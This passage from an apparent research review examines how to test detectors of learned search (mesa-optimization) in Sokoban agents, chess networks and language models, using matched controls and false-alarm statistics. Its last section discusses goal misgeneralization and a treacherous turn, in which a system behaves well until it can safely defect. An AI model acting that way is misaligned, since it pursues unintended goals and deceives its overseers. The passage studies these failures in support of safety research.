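| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
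| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

If a searchless network maps each board directly to a move and represents no route, the same edit would only disturb it and should succeed about as often as an edit with random vectors. For the agent's route, random vectors succeeded about 30% of the time on average, with wide variation between random probes, so a detector with a low threshold would raise false alarms.

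But a searchless network might instead identify the level, retrieve a complete stored route and follow it. Editing that route would redirect the network as reliably as editing a plan redirects a planner. The edit therefore tests for look-ahead, and an alarm does not show that the network searches.

A harder version of the test could distinguish a planner from a network that recalls routes. The edit on the agent's route specifies only the first step of the detour, so the agent has to fill in the rest. A planner should be able to do this in a layout unlike any in its training, while a network that recalls routes would need a suitable route in memory. Bush and colleagues provide some evidence that the Sokoban agent can handle unfamiliar layouts, with examples in which it forms plans on boards with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear during play.

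Another test is to give the network extra time to compute. The behavioral proof does not cover this test because the matched inputs do not include the extra rounds. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes in its activations became more accurate over successive rounds of computation, which stored answers would not easily explain. The test only works on networks that can run for longer, which excludes the chess transformers.

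The content of an edit matters as much as its success rate. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a Sokoban agent of the same design stores its routes in individual channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. They edited different kinds of channels and counted how often this made the agent switch to a move they had chosen.

| What the edited channels represent | Successful edits |
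|---|---|
| Next action, pooled across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Future paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Future paths of the agent | 53.2% |

The highest scores come from editing channels that represent only the next action. Every network that chooses moves has to represent its next action somewhere, so a control that doesn't plan could also score close to 100% on that edit. A high score is evidence of look-ahead only if the experimenter edited information about later moves.

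### Testing for the parts of search

A stricter detector would look separately for candidates, an evaluation of their consequences, and a comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights in the Sokoban agent that correspond fairly well to each:

- **Candidates.** Some weights extend routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, two routes to the same target appear at once.
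- **Evaluation.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These spread back along a route and erase it, which allows another route to develop.
- **Comparison.** Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest one wins. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between two of these channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

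This is stronger evidence than a successful edit, because it identifies a procedure in the weights that can build new routes. The evidence that the agent evaluates routes is the least complete. In training, the agent lost reward for every step it took, but the route activations do not measure length. A shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the activations similar to a value function and conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. A strict reader of the 2019 definition could reply that a race between routes selects one without an explicit score. The agent is therefore a good positive control for detectors of search, but a more debatable one for detectors of optimizers.

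A searchless chess network would pass the tests for candidates and comparison too easily, because any policy network scores many moves and converts the scores into probabilities, where raising one lowers the others. A detector could use the raw scores instead. Suppose an edit improves the continuation of move B. If the raw score of move A falls as a result, the network compares the lines internally, and if it stays the same, the lines compete only in the conversion to probabilities.

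Evaluation is the part that should distinguish the two networks. An experimenter could add a distant piece that blocks a familiar mate, as suggested earlier, which should lower the line's score in a network that evaluates consequences. A student trained on enough such exceptions would also give the line a lower score, so the experimenter would need exceptions that neither network saw in training.

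### Planning tests for language models

Language models write one word or word fragment at a time, and each step can use activations from earlier steps. Those activations may therefore contain information about a later word for different reasons. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it does not help with the next word. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what the next word requires, and some of this happens to be useful later.

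Wu and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the training. In ordinary training, an error on a later word also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Their "myopic" training blocks those adjustments, so the model isn't trained to prepare for later words. On an artificial task designed to require preparation, the ordinary network did well and the myopic one did little better than always answering zero. For the small language model GPT-2, the average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. Most of GPT-2's use of earlier text therefore did not depend on being trained to prepare for later words, although the gap in loss grew in larger models.

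A myopic model is a useful negative control for preparation across steps, but not for search within a single step. A chess policy network that handles each position separately is myopic because it passes no activations from one move to the next. It could still search within one forward pass if that helped it choose the current move.

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from a 2025 study of rhyme by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

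Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test with two criteria. First, a feature must promote a particular later word. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word from the text. The smaller model Gemma-2-2B also completed the couplet with "habit", but no feature met both criteria. Its features for "habit" affected the text only at the last word, so they concluded that the model improvised. Of 60 programming tasks that this model solved, they classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised and 36 as neither.

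These criteria can distinguish between models that both produce a valid rhyme, which a test of the rhymes alone could not do. But they require only that a model represent one future word that shapes the text before it, and a model that had memorized a couplet could meet them too. A detector that flags a searchless partner might be detecting look-ahead rather than search. Haiku's two candidate words are closer to search, but they do not show that the model computed where each word would lead and compared the results.

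Hanna and Ameisen also require the planned word to shape the text before it so that the word fits. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", for example, a feature for "accountant" should make the model write "an" instead of "a". They found this in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model. Boosting such features corrected many wrong articles in the models they tested, while boosting random features did not help. In couplets, however, steering the same model toward a new rhyme at the end of the first line worked about 40% of the time, but the resulting second line did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original line did.

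The tests also disagree about similar models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan implicitly. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models from three families. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B rarely did, although the probes had worked on them too.

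Much of this disagreement concerns what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues also count steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of one. That word determines the rhyme, so steering there may only change what the model has to rhyme with. Ma and Rui look for a point at which the rhyme starts to depend on the line break instead of that word.

Maar and colleagues also use a measure that would fail on a matched pair for the same reason MEG would. They remove the last word from the second line of a couplet and check whether the model restores the rhyme without seeing the first line. Because the measure uses only the model's outputs, two models with identical outputs on these prompts would get the same score, even if only one of them had planned.

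### Has anyone run a detector on a matched pair?

No published experiment appears to have run an optimizer detector on a searching network and a searchless one with matched outputs. The closest behavioral precedent is a two-step task study by Akam and colleagues, in which planning agents and latent-state agents made very similar choices. But the researchers wrote those agents by hand, and their test used only the agents' choices.

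Rofin and colleagues made the closest internal comparison, running the same probes on small language models with ordinary and myopic training. The probes did about equally well on both for almost all of the features tested. But these were mostly features of grammar, not plans, and the models were poorly matched. The loss was 2.53 for the ordinary models and 3.29 for the myopic ones, so the myopic models gave the correct next word a little under half as much probability, on a geometric average.

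GPT-2 with and without myopic training is a better match, since the same calculation gives a difference of about 11%. Someone could run the planning tests on that pair now, but GPT-2 may plan too little for any test to detect. The performance gap also grows in larger models, where preparation matters more.

### Counting false alarms

If someone builds a set of pairs and the detector raises no alarms on the controls, the limit on its false-alarm rate is the one given earlier, about 14% for 20 independent controls and just under 5% for 59. A single alarm among the 20 would raise the limit to about 22%, and getting it below 5% with one alarm would take 93 controls.

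The experimenter must fix the detector's threshold before the test. They must also report its results on the searching networks, because a detector that never fires has no false alarms. Even a perfect record on 20 pairs is compatible with a detector that catches 86% of searching networks and fires on 14% of searchless ones. If 10% of the networks that developers test contain search, only about 41% of that detector's alarms would be correct. After a perfect record on 59 pairs, the same calculation gives about 68%.

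These limits assume independent controls. Networks trained from different random seeds with the same design, data and training method are likely to share the property that fools a detector. If each recipe supplies m networks, and the detector's verdicts within a recipe have correlation ρ, then n networks are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 60 controls from six recipes, with ten seeds each and no alarms. If the verdicts are uncorrelated, the limit is just under 5%. At a correlation of 0.5, the 60 networks are worth about 11, and the limit is 24%. If all seeds of a recipe always get the same verdict, they are worth six, and the limit is 39%.

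Positive controls have the same problem. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of their planning mechanism in four more networks trained from different random seeds. This is good evidence that the training recipe reliably produces planners, but a detector that recognized all five networks might still miss search in a network with a different design.

### What an alarm on a control can mean

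If a detector fires on a supposedly searchless network, the detector may be bad, the control may contain search, or the definition of an optimizer may be too vague to settle the case.

A bad detector responds to something other than search, such as skill or a remembered route. If a detector fires on a lookup network, the natural conclusion is that it is bad, because anyone can check the weights and see that the network makes no comparisons. A detector is also likely to be bad if it stops firing when the experimenter holds the suspected property constant.

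A fault in the control is more plausible if the control is a distilled network, since distillation may have taught it to search. If it did, the detector was right, and the network belongs with the positive controls. The experimenter should move it there only on independent evidence, such as finding that its weights extend and prune lines of play, because relying on the detector's own result would be circular.

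If researchers agree on what the network computes but disagree about whether it is an optimizer, the problem is the definition. Suppose a chess network scores each of 30 moves using stored patterns and plays the move with the highest score. One researcher might call this a very small search over moves, while another might call it a table with 30 outputs. Further measurements would not resolve their disagreement. They would have to decide, preferably before testing the detector, how much evaluation a network must do while it runs to count as an optimizer.

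## Does the line between amortized heuristics and search hold?

It would be easy to decide how much evaluation counts as search if networks fell into two clearly separate groups. Some alignment researchers think they nearly do, because working out an answer and recalling one are different kinds of computation. Others expect trained networks to mix the two so thoroughly that any boundary would be a convention. This matters for negative controls because a network near a vague boundary can't serve as a known example of either kind.

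### The case for a real line

Direct optimization works out an answer when a situation arises. Given a situation s and a score U, it looks for

a* = argmax over actions a of U(s, a)

Amortized optimization starts from many situations that already have good answers. It fits a function f, with adjustable constants φ, to those examples:

φ* = argmin over φ of Σ loss(f_φ(s_i), a_i*)

After that, it answers every new situation by computing f_φ*(s), without comparing any actions.

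Suppose a developer has a language model and a second model that scores its answers. The developer can have the language model write 100 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimization. Or they can train the language model on the scores until its first answer is usually a good one, which is amortized optimization.

People who defend the line expect search and amortized heuristics to respond differently to extra computation. Given enough time, a tree search can find the best move in any chess position from the rules alone. More training brings an amortized player closer to the best possible prediction of the answers in its data. If the data contain only failed attempts at a problem, the player gets better at predicting failed attempts.

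They also expect the two methods to generalize differently. A direct optimizer can find a line by search that nobody has ever played, so it may depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior. An amortized player depends on how well its learned function extends to new inputs, and should mostly stay close to what it learned.

Chess offers some support for both expectations. Leela's network sometimes finds a puzzle's solution in its middle layers and then outputs another move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that the full engine recovers such solutions with enough tree search. It needs more search when the tree starts from the final layer's move probabilities than from the previous layer's, so the learned preference delays finding the right move but does not prevent it. By contrast, when Miłosz and colleagues gave a Leela network further training without search, it recovered no solution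 to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

Neither difference is absolute. Using the extra computation to run a planner in more positions, then training on the results, moves the stored answers toward the planner's. AlphaZero-style tree search also relies on stored preferences, because it seldom visits moves to which its policy network assigns a low probability. Defenders of the line accept that the strongest systems combine search and stored heuristics in this way.

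Some of them add that a powerful direct optimizer is hard to build in a network with a fixed number of layers and no loops. Critics reply that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that the space of such networks is very large. The transformer that learned to merge paths supports the critics' view, at least for small maps.

*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) gives explicit weights that let a constant-depth transformer carry out one step of a search algorithm when its input contains a record of the steps so far. The transformer outputs the algorithm's exact probability of visiting each possible next state. The search is spread over many passes, as in the two-layer network that performs depth-first search, so whether such a system counts as searching depends on whether one examines a single pass or the entire run.

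### The case for a continuum

A chess grandmaster with one second to move relies mostly on intuition, but years of slow calculation have shaped that intuition, and the grandmaster may still check a forced reply or two. Some researchers expect trained networks to work like this, with a large stock of heuristics, some of which contain fragments of search. They see no point at which a network would go from no search to full search. They also make the testable prediction that a general-purpose language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one tree search algorithm can play both.

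Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 definition, questions whether that definition covers all the processes that matter. It divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try any option, find out how good it is and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as guiding a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt in which every choice counts.

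Selection and control processes are often nested. A chess program is a control process because it plays each game only once, but it chooses its moves by selection. Evolution is a selection process that produces controllers. An efficient search also contains a controller, because each evaluation takes time and the program must choose what to try next.

Demski considers placing selection and control on a spectrum according to how hard it is to evaluate an option, but this does not fit every case. At one end, evaluation is effortless, so a system can check every option and take the best. At the other, evaluation is impossible, so the system has to commit to an untested option, which is pure control. However, a thermostat with perfect information about the temperature still selects nothing, while a game-tree search is a selection process even though it can only estimate how good a move is. Demski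 suggests that selection and control may be different ways of analyzing a system rather than different kinds of system.

NicholasKees and janus also make the line less clear by pointing out that search need not run over complete solutions. A chess player can search over threats, since any good plan has to deal with them, or over familiar groups of pieces. They suggest measuring in bits how much a process narrows the options, where going from 2^N candidates to one takes N bits, and asking where those bits come from.

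Suppose a position has 32 legal moves, so choosing one takes 5 bits. If a network's learned heuristics narrow the 32 moves to 4, and the network then chooses among those by comparing where they lead, the heuristics contribute 3 bits and search contributes 2. In another network, heuristics might contribute 4 bits and search 1. By this measure, search is a matter of degree, and the only sharp boundary is where search contributes zero bits.

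The argument from generalization is also weaker if a network can search over compressed concepts. Chess masters remember real positions much better than novices, but NicholasKees and janus note that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network that searches over such concepts could also fail in unfamiliar positions, just as stored heuristics do.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post, accepts that heuristics and search lie on a continuum but argues that training leaves most networks near the heuristic end. It responds to the argument that a training process that favors simplicity should favor search, because a search program is much shorter than the list of good moves it would produce. The post objects that program length ignores running time. Human programmers often write a short program and let it run for a long time, but gradient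 descent adjusts the constants of a computation whose size is already fixed, perhaps 50 serial steps of 100 million operations each. Search would therefore use up capacity that could otherwise hold better heuristics.

The post allows an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that some heuristics help with a very wide range of problems and that large searches break down into smaller ones, both of which could make search worth learning. The networks studied so far fit the post's argument fairly well. The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban and path-finding, where layouts vary greatly and a wrong step can ruin the attempt or achieve nothing, while the evidence from chess is mixed. If the argument is right, suitable negative controls should be common, but a general tendency of training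 doesn't prove that a particular network lacks search.

### From all evaluation to all search

The continuum has an exact form in games like chess. Let V*(s) be the true value of position s for the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and let T(s, a) be the position after move a. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the true value of a move is

Q*(s, a) = 1 − V*(T(s, a))

and V*(s) is the highest of these values. A full search calculates them by following every line to the end of the game. A network that had stored them exactly could choose an equally good move by a single comparison.

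Other planners mix the two methods. Suppose that a program has an estimate V̂ of each position's value and searches d moves deep:

V_0(s) = V̂(s)

V_d(s) = max over a of [1 − V_(d−1)(T(s, a))]

In finished games, the program uses the actual result. If V̂ is exact, V_d equals V* at every depth, so searching does not improve the estimate. If the search reaches the end of every line, the program never uses V̂. Between these extremes, a better estimate can make up for a shallower search.

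The equivalence is complete only if the values include the distance to the end of the game. Otherwise, a player with perfect values could still move aimlessly in a won position without making progress toward the win, as the network distilled from Stockfish did.

Even with inexact values, searches of different depths will choose the same move in some positions. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, every V_d is too, because taking a maximum cannot enlarge the largest error. So if the best move leads the next by more than 2ε, searches of every depth from one move upward choose it. With errors of at most 3 percentage points, a lead of 7 points is enough. In such positions, no test of move choice can show how deep a program searched.

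Ruoss and colleagues measured three points in this family for each of two engines. The ratings below are from the published version of their paper and differ somewhat from those in the preprint.

| How the player chooses | Network evaluations per move | AlphaZero: Elo, puzzles | Leela: Elo, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1 | 1777, 56.1% | 2292, 88.6% |
| Best value after one move | about 30 | 1992, 82.0% | 2418, 95.9% |
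| Tree search, 400 simulations | up to 400 | 2470, 95.6% | 2858, 99.6% |

Comparing values one move ahead added 215 points to AlphaZero and 126 to Leela, and tree search added another 478 and 440. But Leela's policy network, with a single evaluation, was 300 points stronger than AlphaZero's one-move comparison, and Leela's one-move comparison came within 52 points of AlphaZero with tree search. A player's strength is therefore weak evidence of which of these three methods it uses. Switching from policy to value comparison also changes which network output the player uses, so the comparison may not account for the whole gain.

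A single scale from evaluation to search is also too simple, because how a program directs its search can matter as much as how much it searches. Stockfish was rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and 2935 when Ruoss and colleagues let it divide about the same total time among the moves itself. Much of what directs the search is stored knowledge.

Some planning programs show explicitly where they search and where they don't. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, used a language model to write a policy for each type of planning problem. Most of a policy's rules have to work whichever object they pick, so the program never has to reconsider those picks. A "choose" rule marks a point where some options may fail and the program may have to go back and try another. The procedure solved 1,709 of 1,890 test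 problems, more than the established planners in the comparison. The policies had few nested choices, so they ran mostly without search.

Anyone can count the choice points in such a policy by reading it, and a policy with none does not search. That boundary is sharp, but it doesn't mark a large difference in how the programs work. A policy with a single, rarely used choice point has far more in common with one that has none than with a program that explores millions of positions.

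Stored knowledge also cannot replace search entirely. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes general policies, which solve every solvable problem of a given type without search, and notes that no perfect policy of this kind exists for intractable problems such as Sokoban. For those problems, the all-evaluation end of the family is a mathematical ideal, and a practical system has to search or accept some failures. This is probably the best argument that the distinction is real, even if individual systems fall between the extremes.

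### Borderline chess players

Some recent chess systems are hard to classify even though their designers have described exactly how they work. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, built a player called DiffuSearch that writes out a possible future before it moves. (They are not the group behind the graph connectivity experiments.)

DiffuSearch is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into data over several rounds. Given the current position, it predicts a sequence of its next move, the resulting position, the reply and so on, up to four moves in all. The sequence starts as noise. In each of 20 rounds, the network predicts the whole sequence, then resets the parts it predicted with the lowest confidence and predicts them again. Every part can influence every other, so a prediction about the third move can change the first.

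The training examples were lines in which Stockfish chose the moves for both sides. All the players in the comparison were small and learned from at most 100,000 games.

| Player, trained on 100,000 games | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Same approach with 100 tree-search simulations | 1469 | 20.7% |
| Action-value network | 1521 | 24.3% |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.5% |

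DiffuSearch's lead over the policy network is large. Its lead over tree search is less impressive, because tree search added only two rating points here, compared with hundreds in the experiments of Ruoss and colleagues. Ye, Wu and colleagues suspect that errors in the value network limited the search. The result therefore doesn't show that DiffuSearch can replace a tree search with a good value network.

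In further experiments with 10,000 games, a plain policy network matched Stockfish's move 22.1% of the time. DiffuSearch matched it 15.1% of the time when trained to predict only future moves, and 41.3% when trained to predict the positions between them as well. When the future moves in the training data were random but the positions followed correctly from them, accuracy was still 39.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how moves change the board, and little from seeing good continuations.

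DiffuSearch looks ahead by design, but it may not search. It generates a single continuation, and adding position values to the sequence did not help. It selects uncertain parts to reset by how probable they are, not by how good the outcome would be. It could still compare alternatives inside its layers, as Leela might. Its forecasts also become unreliable quickly. In the version trained on 10,000 games, only about half of its predictions for the fourth move were legal.

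Ruoss and colleagues call their action-value player searchless, while Ye, Wu and colleagues count it as "depth-one search", although nobody disputes what the program does.

Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, describe an engine that plans without deep search. They trained a transformer to place positions with similar Stockfish evaluations close together in a space of many dimensions. They then averaged the locations of positions in which White can force mate, did the same for Black, and took the difference:

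advantage axis = mean location of White's wins − mean location of Black's wins

A position's score is the cosine of the angle between its location and this axis. The engine chooses a move with a beam search. It scores the position after every legal move, keeps the best three, scores every continuation of those, and repeats this to a fixed depth.

| Search depth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
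| Elo of the larger model | 2115 | 2318 | 2433 | 2538 | 2593 |

Miłosz and colleagues group this engine and DiffuSearch with players that almost eliminate search during play. That understates how much the beam search does. With about 30 legal moves per position, a search of depth six scores roughly 30 positions at the first level and 90 at each of the next five, or 480 in all. That is more than the 400 simulations in AlphaZero's tree search. The beam is narrow and cannot return to a line it has dropped, but the complete engine still searches, whatever happens inside its network, because it generates candidates, evaluates where they lead and compares them.

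### Three ways to draw the line

Researchers who need a workable rule could ask whether a system compares candidates, performs better with more computation, or can pursue a new objective without retraining. The systems described so far differ on these criteria.

| System | Compares where candidates lead | Gains from added computation | Can take a new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup network | no | no | no |
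| Chess policy network | not established | cannot use any | no |
| Best value after one move | yes, one move deep | only if the code looks further | only through changes to the code |
| DiffuSearch | not shown | slightly, from more rounds | untested |
| Beam search | yes | yes | perhaps, with a new axis |
| AlphaZero's tree search | yes | yes | partly, since its networks learned the old one |

Comparing candidates is closest to the 2019 definition, provided each score depends on evaluating where the candidate leads. Some of the features that Lin and colleagues identified in Leela's BT4 network respond when the network rates the whole position as clearly winning or losing. This is an evaluation of the current position, not of each candidate's outcome.

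The comparison rule is also hard to apply when the answer is negative. NicholasKees and janus warn that an experiment usually tests something narrower than the question behind it. If a linear probe finds no candidate moves, the network may still be comparing moves in a format the probe cannot read, or comparing threats instead.

The gain from added computation is much easier to measure in a program with an adjustable search. The nearest equivalent in a fixed network is to read a move from each successive layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* did this with a 15-layer Leela network. The moves had a rating of 993 after six layers, 1117 after twelve, 1670 after fourteen and 2268 after all fifteen.

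If each layer added another round of the same search, the gains should come early and then shrink. Instead, performance stayed flat for many layers and then rose steeply, and the middle layers' ranking of moves barely correlated with the final ranking. This is weak evidence against a repeated search, because training never required the middle layers to produce moves, and they may hold useful results in a form that the output can't yet use. The criterion also has false positives, since a network that sharpens a blurred image over several rounds gains from computation without comparing any plans.

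Reuse under a new objective is closer to what worries safety researchers. A system that can take any goal as input and pursue it competently is powerful. NicholasKees and janus expect general-purpose search to have a separable component that specifies the target. If researchers found that component, they could change it and check whether the network's plans changed to match.

But a simple device can also change goals without comparing options, as a thermostat does when someone turns its dial. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, one participant defines search as a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. The post's author objects that this would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations by direct calculation. The definition also misses a mesa-optimizer with one built-in objective, as do the tests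 that change the goal of a game.

For a detector of optimizers in the 2019 sense, strict comparison is the right standard, and the other tests can provide supporting evidence. A negative control should fail all three tests. The lookup network does, and so does a small planning policy with no choice points and a fixed goal. Nobody has established that any of the strong chess networks fails all three. Researchers can therefore build controls even though the boundary is vague, but a false-alarm rate measured on clear cases will not carry over to mixed ones.

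### Is a correct "no search" verdict reassuring?

Even if a detector correctly reports no search in a distilled network, the network may still act on a harmful objective, because distillation copies what the teacher does. If a planner from the red-door mazes seeks red things, a student trained on its moves will also head for red things in similar mazes. The student doesn't need to represent that goal or compare routes. "Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search" predicts that AlphaZero's policy network does not search, but suggests that it might generalize badly in ways similar to the search it imitates.

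Goal misgeneralization is the failure in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The formal definition in *CoinRun* (2023) refers only to behavior. Let R be the intended reward. An agent misgeneralizes if there is another reward R′ such that:

1. in the training environments, it behaves as a maximizer of R would, and also as a maximizer of R′ would;
2. in the new environments, it behaves as a maximizer of R′ would, but not as a maximizer of R would.

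Stored heuristics can satisfy both conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learns to reach a coin in a fixed place. When the coin is moved, the agent may skillfully avoid obstacles on its way to the wrong position. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites another agent that learned to collect keys for opening boxes. In a new setting, it kept collecting keys long after it had more than it could use. Both are failures of behavior that could be identified without evidence that the agents searched.

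Demski similarly thinks that a controller without internal selection could be severely misaligned and steer the world powerfully toward a bad outcome. Such a controller would be less likely to make a treacherous turn, in which a system works out that it should behave well until it can safely stop. Demski adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to say this with confidence.

A serious counterargument is that search may be what lets a system pursue its goal in situations its training did not cover. If both maze robots have the wrong destination, a blocked corridor stops only the one with the table, so it does less harm than the one that searches.

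"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" explains how greater competence can make a planner more dangerous. A planner uses a model of how the world responds to its actions and a model of which outcomes are good. Improving the first usually makes the planner more capable in new situations, but if the second is wrong, it also helps the planner pursue the wrong goal. A correct negative verdict from a detector means this particular danger is less likely. Chess networks without search lose strength in shuffled starting positions, which also suggests that they are less capable in new situations, although those tests did not show that search would have prevented the loss.

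How much safety this provides depends on how far new situations differ from training. A chess student is trained only on chess, so an unusual arrangement of pieces may make it play badly. A system trained on a very wide range of tasks could have heuristics for nearly every situation that matters, including ones where it could do damage. It would not need to invent a plan if its training data already contained a similar one. The coin agent shows that skills such as avoiding obstacles can carry over even when the intended goal does not.

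A verdict about a network also doesn't cover the programs people build around it. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero with search should score about 98% of the points against its policy network alone. A language model that writes intermediate steps and reads them back can search over many passes, even if no single pass contains a search. A developer who relies on a negative verdict would have to test the complete system and repeat the test whenever someone adds a loop, a memory or a planner.
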